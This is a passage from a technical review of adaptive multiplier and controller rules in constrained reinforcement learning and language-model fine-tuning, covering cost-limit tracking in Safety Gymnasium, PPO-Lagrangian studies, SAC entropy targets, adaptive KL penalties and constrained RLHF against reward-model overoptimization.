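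An ablation tested the moving target and the rule for choosing ω separately. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate was 33% for full ADRC and 79% for PID. Removing one component gave a violation rate of 54% and an average cost of 34.7, and removing the other gave 65% and 36.4, while the full method's average cost was 21.2. The study's tables are inconsistent about which result belongs to which component. With TRPO, if the labels in the more detailed table are correct, the moving target alone lowered PID's violation rate from 45% to 41%, the choice of ω alone lowered it to 32%, and both together lowered it to 29%. If so, most of the benefit came from how the gains were chosen, and a well-tuned PID controller might have achieved much of it.

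### How a quadratic penalty adds damping

The quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian damps oscillation in the same way as PID's proportional term. For an upper limit, with g = J_C − d as the violation and ρ as the strength of the penalty, training subtracts the following from the return:

(1/2ρ)(max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ²)

As long as λ + ρg is positive, this equals λg + (ρ/2)g², and the effective weight on cost is λ + ρg. With λ fixed at 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the weight is 0.9 at a cost of 65 and 0.4 at a cost of 15. In deep learning, one policy update consists of many gradient steps. PID control holds λ fixed during those steps, whereas the penalty can weaken as soon as the estimated violation shrinks.

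The penalty also breaks ties between policies. In the earlier two-policy example, where p is the probability of the fast behavior, every value of p was equally good at the correct multiplier of 0.2. With the penalty, the objective at λ = 0.2 is 5 − (ρ/2)(50p − 25)² near the limit, which is maximized only at p = 0.5. This also limits the effect of an error in λ. At λ = 0.19 and ρ = 0.01, the best policy has a cost of 26, compared with 50 without the penalty.

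### Penalties on single actions

The tie-breaking works because the penalty applies to the average cost. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, instead apply the penalty to the expected cost of each action. Their method, ALGD, uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. Unlike a single bell curve over actions, such a policy can represent several separate good choices.

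Each refinement step follows the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−L/β), where L is the negated Lagrangian (lower is better) and β controls randomness. A swing in the multiplier λ therefore reshapes the whole distribution of actions. Early in training, inaccurate estimates of reward and cost also make the gradients irregular. Cheng and colleagues found that a diffusion policy guided by the standard Lagrangian had unstable multipliers and repeatedly exceeded the cost limit. The quadratic penalty adds curvature near the limit, in the directions that change the cost, and leaves the Lagrangian's shape unchanged well inside the limit.

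With the penalty, the policy reached the limit much sooner and λ settled at zero, so the estimated cost must have spent some time below the limit. ρ worked best between 0.5 and 2. Training stayed unstable at smaller values, and at much larger ones the policy concentrated on so few actions that it explored too little.

Cheng and colleagues also added the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that rewards randomness and draws actions from a bell curve. The penalty did not consistently improve results, and they attribute this to the bell curve. The result suggests that the penalty's curvature alone is not enough to stabilize every policy.

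They prove that the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof assumes that each action this policy takes meets the limit on its own. A policy that has to mix behaviors to reach an average violates this assumption. In the two-policy example, with λ = 0.2 and their default ρ of 1, the fast behavior would get a return of 10 and a penalty of about 317, so the robot would always choose the slow behavior and end up 25 below the target. A penalty on each action therefore suits a safety limit better than a target for the average.

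### One multiplier per state

A limit on the average cost of an episode needs only one multiplier. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider the stricter requirement that the robot be safe from every starting state. Each state x then needs its own multiplier and has its own constraint, F(x) ≤ 0, where F(x) is the discounted number of unsafe steps that follow from x. There are infinitely many states, so a neural network computes the multiplier from the state.

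Sharing one multiplier network among all states makes oscillation worse. If a robot keeps touching the edge of a hazard, raising the multiplier there also raises it in the safe space nearby, because both depend on the same network weights. If the multiplier overshoots, so does the penalty on the safe space, and the robot starts to avoid ground it could use. Later updates may also erase a penalty that is still needed, because once the robot stays away from a hazard, recent data contain few examples of it.

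Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, combines the quadratic penalty with a different way of training this network. It computes a target for each state, max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), and trains the network to reduce the squared error between its output and the target. Where the target is positive, the first training step moves the weights in the same direction as the standard update. If the targets then stay fixed, later steps can correct nearby states whose multipliers have moved too far. ALaM takes five of these steps after every 200 policy steps. While violations remain large, it also raises ρ by 1% at a time, to a maximum of 5.

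The ALaM experiments used SAC on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, and relaxed the constraint to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. The relaxation also allows the multipliers to fall again, which they could not do with a limit of zero. The standard update oscillated strongly with either a single multiplier or a multiplier network. PID control and the augmented Lagrangian, each with a single multiplier, reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return. ALaM trained more smoothly and had the best overall balance of return and cost.

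When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but updated the multiplier network by ordinary gradient ascent, oscillations increased and performance fell, so the penalty alone was not enough to stabilize the network. Their summary scores rescale the final costs on each task and treat lower costs as better, so they mostly measure how well ALaM suppresses cost rather than how closely it tracks a target level. They list detailed settings for ALaM but no gains for the PID baseline, so it is hard to judge whether the baseline was tuned as carefully.

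Zhang and colleagues also prove that the multipliers converge, assuming that the networks have no approximation error, that the return is concave in the policy, and that F is convex in it. They say their argument needs the curvature assumptions because the usual way to obtain such curvature, describing policies by their occupancy measures, is difficult with infinitely many constraints.

### Final costs with a scaled penalty

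The correction that CSPO makes when the cost is above the limit is also a quadratic penalty, and it is weaker where the cost changes steeply with the policy's weights. Its parameter α is the fraction of a violation that one correction is meant to remove. Belouadah and colleagues compared the final costs of 12 methods, including CSPO, on nine tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives the results for CSPO and for PPO with the standard and PID updates.

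| | CSPO | Standard update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.5 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 18.0 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.5 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 7.1 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 4.8 | 30.5 | 24.7 |
| CarButton | 23.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| PointButton | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| PointGoal | 23.7 | 22.0 | 25.1 |
| Average size of the error | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

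CSPO finished below the limit on every task, by at most 1.6 on the four navigation tasks and by an average of 11 on the five speed-limit tasks. Below the limit, only the slow decline of λ pushes the robot to use more of its allowance. APPO, an earlier method whose quadratic penalty doesn't adjust to steepness, finished within 1 of the limit on CarGoal, PointButton and PointGoal, but its final value on Swimmer was 2.6.

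A low final cost didn't always mean a low return. On Hopper, CSPO earned a return of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while PID earned 1,579 at 21.4. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned less than PID, with 2,008 at a cost of 15.5 compared with 2,798 at 24.2. If the agent had to reach a cost of 25, CSPO would have fallen short on both tasks, whatever its return.

PID had the smallest average error, but its returns on the navigation tasks were low. On CarGoal it had a return of only 6.2 at a cost of 24.6, whereas the standard update had a return of 27.7 at a cost of 26.8. On PointGoal the return was 6.4 with PID and 21.8 with the standard update. PID's gains evidently didn't suit these tasks. Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for each type of task, 0.85 for speed limits and 0.3 for navigation, so CSPO had some task-specific tuning. They also propose setting α automatically, in proportion to the current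 violation.

These baselines make the tracking problem look much smaller than the ADRC experiments do. On CarGoal, PPO with the standard update averaged a cost of 40.1 over all of training in the ADRC study, but finished at 26.8 in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison. The settings may differ, but the second figure also covers only the last 100 rounds of training, which leaves out most of the period when the robot was still far from its limit. Within those rounds, it averages only the middle half of the values, which obscures late oscillations and unusually bad seeds.

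Such averages leave out, for example, how long CSPO took to recover from a violation. On Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, recovery took 2 to 4 rounds of training on average when the cost responded weakly to changes in the policy's weights, and 5 to 7 when it responded strongly, because CSPO then took more cautious steps.

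## Where final costs land: a 2,480-run study of PPO-Lagrangian

Most comparisons of multiplier rules use one cost limit, usually 25, and a few seeds. Spoor and colleagues at Leiden University trained PPO-Lagrangian 2,480 times to see how the multiplier affects the final return and cost. They publish the mean and standard deviation of the final cost at two limits per task, so we can calculate how far above or below a limit training tends to end.

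The study covers eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and four are velocity tasks, which set a speed limit, for the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each step above the speed limit costs 1, so a cost of 400 means the robot ran too fast for 400 of its 1,000 steps. The first version (October 2025) covered only the navigation tasks at a cost limit of 25. The March 2026 revision added the velocity tasks and the second cost limit.

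For each task, the study trained ten seeds at each of 25 fixed values of the Lagrange multiplier λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. These 2,000 runs give a multiplier profile, which is two curves showing final return and final cost against λ. The study estimates the best multiplier for a given cost limit as the value of λ where the smoothed cost curve crosses that limit. The remaining 480 runs compare this fixed value with the standard update and PID control, at limits of 10 and 25 for navigation tasks and 25 and 400 for velocity tasks. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and the whole study took about 57,000 hours of processor-core time.

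The estimated multipliers followed no obvious pattern. At a limit of 25 they ranged from 0.73 for pushing a box to 4.33 for pressing buttons, and at a limit of 10 the estimate for the button task was 7.95. These values are surprising because all runs used Stooke and colleagues' gradient rescaling, which should put the correct λ at 1. Noise may explain part of the gap, since it makes a measured gradient longer. If noise tripled the length of the cost gradient and did not change the reward gradient, the two would balance at λ = 3.

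Because of the rescaling, the effective weight on cost in this study is λ times the ratio of two gradient lengths. That ratio changes throughout training, so the weight changes even when λ is fixed. The runs therefore don't directly test the theory that a single constant weight solves the constrained problem.

### What a tighter limit costs in return

A Pareto frontier shows the best return available at each level of cost. Spoor and colleagues estimate it by plotting the final return of the fixed-multiplier runs against their final cost. The frontier's slope is the return a robot gives up for each unit of cost it avoids. In the earlier example with a slow and a fast behavior, the frontier was a straight line with a slope of 0.2.

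The same cost limit can sharply reduce return on one task and barely affect it on another. On the goal task, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the standard update's final cost from 25.5 to 9.1 and its return from 22.8 to 6.6, about one unit of return per unit of cost. On the circle task, the same change cut the cost from 19.9 to 9.6 without reducing return. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method at several limits, some where the return-cost frontier is steep and some where it is flat.

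On Hopper, the estimated frontier is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true frontier is concave, so its slope can't increase with cost, because mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one would beat the policies in the dip. The estimated frontier thus describes what PPO found in these runs, smoothed across seeds whose results varied a lot.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35 in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. PPO-Lagrangian adapted to each limit on every task. Return followed the expected concave shape, as tightening the limit by 10 reduced return far more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

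Spoor and colleagues conclude that the velocity tasks have more restrictive limits, because their frontiers are generally steeper. They also note that the difference in steepness comes from the scale of the returns, which run into the thousands on velocity tasks and rarely pass 50 on navigation tasks. This weakens their conclusion, because the limit matters less on the velocity tasks when measured as a share of the return. Loosening it from 25 to 400 raised the standard update's return by 9% on Walker2d and 7% on HalfCheetah and left it unchanged on Hopper. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which trained a different kind of agent on budgets of up to 30, also found that the budget made little difference to the return on most velocity tasks.

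On Ant, the return fell by a fifth when the limit rose to 400. Every policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400, so a looser limit can't lower the best achievable return. The drop must come from training or from chance.

### Signed errors

Subtracting the limit from each published mean gives the tracking errors below. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across ten seeds.

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Standard update | PID |
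|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | −6.1 ± 2.6 | −0.4 ± 2.4 | −5.9 ± 4.0 |
| Goal | 10 | −1.5 ± 4.8 | −0.9 ± 2.5 | +17.5 ± 2.1 |
| Button | 10 | +1.4 ± 2.1 | −2.2 ± 1.5 | +5.6 ± 4.3 |
| Push | 10 | +1.9 ± 2.4 | −1.1 ± 3.7 | +0.7 ± 2.3 |
| Circle | 25 | −20.3 ± 3.9 | −5.1 ± 7.7 | −1.6 ± 6.6 |
| Goal | 25 | +0.5 ± 1.8 | +0.5 ± 0.6 | +5.8 ± 2.0 |
| Button | 25 | −10.9 ± 4.9 | +1.7 ± 2.3 | −0.2 ± 8.4 |
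| Push | 25 | +3.1 ± 5.9 | +0.4 ± 2.4 | −4.6 ± 3.3 |
| Hopper | 25 | −18.7 ± 6.3 | −0.5 ± 6.2 | +1.6 ± 15.7 |
| Walker2d | 25 | −22.0 ± 3.8 | −2.4 ± 5.6 | +4.8 ± 12.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −20.2 ± 3.0 | −2.7 ± 15.1 | −8.2 ± 28.3 |
| Ant | 25 | −24.5 ± 1.0 | +2.8 ± 5.0 | −6.4 ± 7.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | +29 ± 199 | −42 ± 35 | −53 ± 45 |
| Walker2d | 400 | +10 ± 319 | −18 ± 59 | +18 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | −116 ± 428 | −85 ± 191 | −13 ± 62 |
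| Ant | 400 | +106 ± 296 | −77 ± 163 | −23 ± 132 |

The mean cost exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 settings with the standard update, 7 with PID and 7 with the fixed multiplier. These counts make the methods look more different than they are, because many of the excesses are tiny or uncertain. With ten seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 standard deviations either side of the mean. By that test, only 6 of the 18 excesses are distinguishable from zero. Three of these occurred with PID on the goal and button tasks, and the other three are between 0.5 and 1.9.

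The average size of the error, ignoring its sign, is more informative. The spread columns give the average standard deviation across seeds.

| | Error, limit 10 | Error, limit 25 | Error, limit 400 | Spread, limit 10 | Spread, limit 25 | Spread, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 2.7 | 15.0 | 65 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 310 |
| Standard update | 1.2 | 2.0 | 55 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 112 |
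| PID | 7.4 | 4.2 | 27 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 66 |

At limits of 10 and 25, the standard update's mean final cost was closest to the limit. This is much better than its reputation for oscillation would suggest, partly because an integral update pushes the average violation towards zero. At a limit of 400, PID was closest, and the standard update ended below the limit on all four tasks.

In each setting, Spoor and colleagues instead pick the method with the highest return among those whose mean cost is within the limit. This rule suits a safety limit but not a target, because it doesn't penalize a method for falling far below the limit. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, they pick the fixed multiplier, which has a mean cost of 284, although its error of −116 is the largest in the table. On Ant at a limit of 25, they reject the standard update because its mean cost is 2.8 over the limit, and pick PID,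 which is 6.4 under the limit and has a slightly lower return.

### Why the fixed multiplier and PID missed

On the velocity tasks with a limit of 25, training with the fixed multiplier ended at costs between 0.5 and 6.3. Spoor and colleagues attribute these low costs to the smoothing of their curves. If the cost falls from several hundred to almost nothing over a narrow range of λ, smoothing spreads the fall over a wider range, and the smoothed curve crosses 25 at a λ where the real cost is already close to zero. On Hopper with a limit of 400, the chosen λ of 0.07 was outside the range they had tested.

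Better curves might not solve the problem, because policies with very different costs can be equally good at the correct multiplier, as in the two-behavior example. The HalfCheetah result at a limit of 400 looks like a case of this. Its costs average 284 and must lie between 0 and 1,000, so their standard deviation can be at most about 450 (slightly more if computed as a sample estimate). The reported value is 428, so most runs must have ended near one of the two extremes. For example, seven runs near 0 and three near 950 would give roughly the published figures, with no run near 400.

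The first version of the study reported that the standard update could achieve a higher return than the best fixed multiplier, and attributed this to training taking a different path when λ changes. The revised results support this less clearly. On the button task at a limit of 25, the standard update had a return of 5.6 at a cost of 26.7, compared with 3.8 at a cost of 14.1 for the fixed multiplier, so the extra cost may account for the extra return. On the push task, the fixed multiplier now has the higher mean return.

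PID's errors probably come from its low gains. Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and the derivative gain to zero. The multiplier λ started at 1 and changed every 20,000 steps, or 1,750 times per run. A violation that averaged 20 over the run would raise λ by only 3.5. On the goal task with a limit of 10, the λ needed according to the profile was 4.67, so λ was probably still rising toward that value when training ended, with the cost at 27.5. Violations on the velocity tasks can reach the hundreds and change λ much faster, which would explain why PID did relatively well at a limit of 400.

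The proportional term had almost no effect, since it added 0.002 to λ at a violation of 20. Stooke and colleagues had damped Doggo's oscillations with proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The Leiden PID runs were therefore close to a standard update with a very small step size, and they provide little evidence about what a well-tuned controller can do. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains.

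CRAX provides a partial check because Tomilin and colleagues tuned each method by sweeping its settings. Across eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, the final policy's mean cost was below 25 in 96% of cases with the standard update and 79% with PID. During training, however, PID accumulated less excess cost on every task where either method broke the limit, though they report this only for the easiest level. PID may therefore be the better choice for a robot that learns in the real world, even if it more often ends slightly above the limit. The percentages don't account for shortfalls, so they can't show which method ended closer to 25.

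### What one run can expect

How far a single run lands from the limit depends on both the average error and the spread across seeds. At a limit of 25, PID's mean cost was closer to the limit on the button task than on the goal task, but its cost on the button task varied about four times as much across seeds. The root-mean-square distance from the limit, which combines error and spread, was about 8.4 on the button task and 6.2 on the goal task. The goal task's error is also easier to deal with because it is consistent.

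For some settings, the published means and standard deviations reveal failures in individual runs. PID's mean cost on HalfCheetah was 16.8, below the limit of 25. But costs can't be negative, so with ten runs, a standard deviation of 28.3 means that at least one run ended at about 60 or higher. On Ant, the fixed multiplier had a mean return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run's return collapsed even though its cost stayed well within the limit.

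Ten seeds are more than most studies use. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 and calculated how precise their final scores would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side of it with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have such close scores that they gave a narrower interval than all 20 did, so a small spread over three seeds is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

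The deployed network is even less predictable than these averages, which cover the last 5% of each run's training and hide most of the variation between updates.

Training length may also matter. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained for 1 million steps and then measured each final policy over 100 episodes. With a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 55 on the goal task and 548 on HalfCheetah. The corresponding Leiden figures, after 35 times as much training, are 25.5 and 22.3. However, Tetteh and Fleming also had the robot take the policy's average action instead of a random draw. A policy that relies on randomness to balance return and cost may behave quite differently when tested this way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

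The Leiden errors may not carry over to other learning algorithms either. In a small test on the circle task with five seeds, Spoor and colleagues found that SAC had a different frontier from PPO's, with a worse balance of return and cost. In CRAX, SAC with a multiplier ended at costs of 5.4 on a goal task and 0.4 on Ant, far below the limit of 25, while PPO-Lagrangian incurred most of the allowed cost on both.

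### Training against a stricter limit

Given this spread, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train against a stricter limit than the one they want to meet. At a limit of 25, the standard update's final costs have an average standard deviation of 5.6. If final costs are normally distributed around the training limit with that standard deviation, training against a limit of 17.8 would bring about 90% of runs below 25. With PID's standard deviation of 10.6, the training limit would have to be about 11.4.

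The navigation results give an idea of how much return is lost by training against a stricter limit. When the standard update trained against a limit of 10, its mean costs were between 7.8 and 9.6. A limit of 25 was more than four standard deviations above the mean on every task, so nearly every run would have met it. Compared with training at 25, the return was unchanged on the circle task but 71% lower on the goal task, 87% lower on the push task and 92% lower on the button task. Training at 18 or 20 would presumably reduce the return less, though the study has no runs at such values.

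A stricter limit helps only if it lowers the cost. On the goal task, PID trained with a limit of 10 still ended at a cost of 27.5, above even the looser limit of 25. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a similar failure on the hardest level of a racing task, where tightening PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 35 to 25 and 15 widened the violation. The experiment used a single seed and 1 million training steps. A violation also widens when the limit falls and the cost stays the same, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the robot became more dangerous.

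Tetteh and Fleming also tested a harder requirement, that the worst tenth of episodes average a cost of no more than 25. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, multiplier methods trained against lower limits met this requirement while still performing the task, again with one seed. On the goal task, they tried four families of stronger constraints, including penalties based on the worst episodes. The return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. Their explanation is that a running robot can often be both safe and fast, whereas in a crowded arena the episodes that stay within the limit either have low returns or are too rare.

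A stricter limit makes matters worse for an agent that must not undershoot. Suppose a cost between 20 and 30 counts as hitting a target of 25. If final costs are normally distributed around 25 with a standard deviation of 5.6, about 63% of runs succeed. Training against a limit of 17.8 protects against costs above 25 but reduces the success rate to 33%, because most runs end below 20. Only a smaller spread makes both overshooting and undershooting less likely.

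Shifting the training limit can correct a consistent error, but the size of the shift has to be estimated from runs at several limits. On the goal task, lowering PID's limit from 25 to 10 reduced its final cost by only 3.4, from 30.8 to 27.5. Subtracting the original excess of 5.8 from the limit and training against 19.2 would therefore probably not bring the cost down to 25. At the observed rate, that would take a limit of about −1, and no policy can have a negative cost.

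## Entropy, KL divergence and reward-model scores held at a target

When Tomilin and colleagues added a cost multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), the agent's cost ended far below its limit. SAC already has another adaptive weight, which controls how randomly the agent acts and usually brings that randomness close to its target. Language-model training uses similar weights to control how far a model moves from its starting point, and in one set of experiments they also held scores from outside evaluators near chosen levels. The rules that adjust these weights barely differ from the integral update, so the weights must work better mostly because of the quantities they control and the objectives they accompany.

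### The entropy target in soft actor-critic

The entropy of a policy in a given state is the average of −log π(a|s) over its possible actions, so it is higher when the policy acts more randomly. It can be negative when actions are continuous. A uniform choice from an interval of width w, for example, has entropy ln w, which is negative when w < 1. The default entropy target is −1 per action dimension. If each action runs from −1 to 1, this corresponds to a uniform choice from an interval of width 0.37, or 18% of the range.

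SAC maximizes the return plus a temperature τ times the entropy. The first version used a fixed temperature, which was hard to choose because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, and these grow as the policy improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, instead required the average entropy to stay at or above a level H\* and treated τ as the Lagrange multiplier. A gradient step then gives:

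τ ← τ − η(H − H\*)

Here H is the current policy's entropy, averaged over a sample of stored states, and η is the step size. This is the integral update with its sign reversed, because the constraint sets a minimum for entropy. With a target of −6, an entropy of −8 and a step size of 0.001, τ rises by 0.002. Implementations often adjust log τ instead, which keeps τ positive.

Haarnoja and colleagues alternate single gradient steps on the policy and the temperature instead of waiting for the policy to settle before each temperature change. They note that the convergence proof for this shortcut assumes convexity, which neural networks don't satisfy, but they found that the shortcut worked in practice. They also expected the entropy to settle at the minimum the constraint allows, because the policy with the highest return in a fully observed task is deterministic.

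Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, trained SAC on three simulated robots in each of two simulators, with 24 seeds per task. The average entropy stayed approximately at the target on all six tasks. Kobayashi considers this a flaw because the target is meant to be a minimum, which should leave the agent free to act more randomly where that helps. Kobayashi proposes adding a learned margin to the minimum in each state, so that the temperature stops pulling the entropy down to a single level.

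A SAC policy for a robot arm had six action dimensions, so its entropy target was −6. In normal tests after training, its entropy averaged −5.61, which is 0.39 above the target. It fell to −7.34 when the arm held a weight of about 0.5 kg and to −7.38 when a person guided the arm by hand. If each error is spread evenly over the six dimensions, the range of likely actions in each dimension is about 7% wider than intended in the normal tests and about 20% narrower in the other two cases. SAC adjusts the temperature using states from its training data, so it doesn't correct the entropy when the robot later meets unfamiliar states.

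Tracking the target closely can cause problems if the target is wrong for that stage of training. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) warns that a low constant target makes the entropy drop quickly, so the agent stops exploring too early. Its method therefore lowers the target gradually. A target may also be unreachable, and the temperature would then keep rising. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026), which uses the same type of update, prevents this by capping the temperature at 1.

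### The adaptive KL penalty

Developers often fine-tune a language model by having it write replies and rewarding those that score well under a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. If the score is the only objective, the replies can become incoherent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) therefore subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to β times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original.

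With a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β to reach a chosen divergence:

e = clip((KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

The first line computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second changes β by a tenth of that, so by at most 2% per update. One experiment had a target of 8 nats (the unit for entropy and KL divergence when they are computed with natural logarithms). At a divergence of 8.8 nats, β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the relative error is 50%, but clipping limits the rise to 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, a small part of the roughly 1,950 updates in a run with 2 million replies in batches of 1,024.

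Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller, but in PID terms it is an integral controller. Each update changes log β in proportion to the error, so log β accumulates past errors. Working with percentages makes the rule independent of the reward scale. If all rewards and the initial β are ten times as large, training proceeds in the same way. Stooke and colleagues had to rescale gradients to make cost multipliers independent of the reward scale.

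The rule became common practice in this type of fine-tuning, but that isn't evidence that its errors are small. More recent methods for training models to reason often use a fixed weight on the KL penalty and no KL target. Zhang and Ba (2026) give this as the standard objective in *EMA Policy Gradient*. They replace the original model in the penalty with a moving average of recent versions, so the penalty limits how quickly the model changes rather than how far it moves in total.

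Even a fixed weight can cause oscillation if it is too large. In Zhang and Ba's simplified analysis, if the moving average keeps 90% of its old value at each update, the gap between the model and the average is multiplied by 0.9 − s each time, where s is the product of the policy's step size, β and the curvature of the KL divergence. At s = 1.2 the factor is −0.3, so the gap shrinks but changes sign at every update. Above s = 1.9 the gap grows.

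### Entropy control in reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models have also started to regulate entropy, because a model that becomes too predictable early in training stops trying new solutions. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows why a fixed weight on entropy may not be enough. In one run, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated drastically after step 200, while performance stopped improving. The proposed rule raises the weight when entropy is below a chosen band and lowers it when entropy is above the band. Within the band, the weight stays the same, so random measurement errors there don't change it.

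The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-sided version with a target of 0.2. The weight changes in steps of 0.005 and applies only while entropy is at or below the target. In training, entropy generally stayed above 0.2, which is evidence that the method can hold a minimum, but the rule has no mechanism for lowering entropy when it is too high.

*EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional and integral terms to correct entropy when it is above or below a target. Its analysis reduces the entropy error to a linear recurrence, much like the one-variable model of a cost multiplier. This assumes that entropy would stay constant without correction. If training keeps pushing entropy down, the controller needs the integral term to remove the error that the proportional term leaves.

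### Reward-model scores held at a level

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so past a certain score, further increases tend to make the replies worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set out to stop the score at that point. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a return target, because the score is itself the reward.

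They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two training scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line a person actually wrote. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. A separate evaluation score, which stood in for human judgment, combined three measures of word overlap with three of variety and length. They chose these six measures because maximizing either training score eventually lowered the evaluation score.

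To find the right levels, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models to maximize one score at a time, with five seeds each and no KL penalty, and tracked the evaluation score, which rose and then fell. The peak for each score gave a "proxy point", the level beyond which more of that score stops helping. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of levels differs from the two separate peaks, so they fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both scores. Its highest point, a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, gave targets that produced better results than the separate peaks.

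They then compared four ways of using the targets.

| Method | Objective | Condition on each score | Weight on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At least the target | Adaptive, 0 to 1 |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Equal to the target | Adaptive, −1 to 1 |
| All-PPO | Maximize both scores | At most the target | Adaptive, 0 to 1 |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize squared distances from the targets | None | Fixed |

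Only ξ-PPO allows weights of either sign. While a score is too low, its weight rises and training rewards higher scores. If the score stays above the target for long enough, the weight becomes negative and training penalizes higher scores. With µ-PPO, the weight can only fall towards zero, so a score can keep rising as a side effect of improving the other score.

PPO-SAT has a different problem because its penalty, as written, applies to individual replies, each of which has an intent score of either 0 or 1. A model that minimized only this penalty would get the intent wrong every time, since 0 is closer than 1 to the target of 0.48. The quadratic penalty on the cost of single actions had the same problem.

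On average over five seeds, ξ-PPO approximately reached both targets. µ-PPO also reached them, but its intent score kept rising past the target, and All-PPO stayed below both. The published curves have no accompanying table of errors, so we can't give a precise tracking error. Moskovitz and colleagues also ran ξ-PPO with both targets 10% lower (0.21 and 0.43) and 10% higher (0.25 and 0.53). The lower targets led to faster early progress but a lower final evaluation, and the higher ones led to overoptimization. The scores evidently responded to changes in the targets, but these results don't show how closely the scores matched the targets.

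A single run of All-PPO looks much worse than the average. Its intent score varied between roughly 0.25 and 0.65, and its multipliers swung widely. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that averages can hide such swings, as happened with the simulated walker. The plotted multipliers appear to go below zero, which contradicts the range listed for All-PPO, so this run may have used different settings. Moskovitz and colleagues don't show a comparable single run of ξ-PPO, whose average might also hide some oscillation.

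Updating the multipliers with very little momentum helped, because with more momentum they stayed high for too long after a score had reached its target. Measuring each score from the actual replies also helped, because the critic's early estimates were inaccurate and could make the algorithm treat a target as met when it wasn't.

The model could not reach some pairs of targets. In another experiment, an automatic search proposed new pairs during training, and ξ-PPO trained the model towards each pair before the search moved on. Without a time limit, the model often spent most of the run on a pair it could hardly reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore limited each pair to an eighth of the run and started the search near the original model's scores.

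*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the approach as a baseline, with a single LLM-based reward model. Tracking curves for reward targets appear to be rare in recent work, so the 2023 experiments remain the main evidence on how closely training can hold reward-model scores to their targets.

### Direct measurement and curvature

One possible explanation for why entropy and KL divergence are easier to hold at a target than return and cost is that the policy itself determines them in each state, whereas return and cost are noisy sums over long episodes. For a bell-curve policy, an algorithm can calculate the entropy from the width of the curve without running the robot. SAC also adjusts the temperature at every gradient step, while the cost multiplier in the Safety Gym study changed only once per batch of about 30 episodes.

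However, the average entropy or KL divergence also depends on which states the policy visits, which the algorithm has to sample. Zhang and Ba describe two versions of the KL penalty. The sequence-level version penalizes each token, or piece of text, for its own divergence and that of all later tokens, while the token-level version penalizes it only for its own. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, the sequence-level signal for the first token is therefore the sum of 1,000 random terms. They recommend the token-level version for long reasoning because of its task performance, not because it tracks a KL target better.

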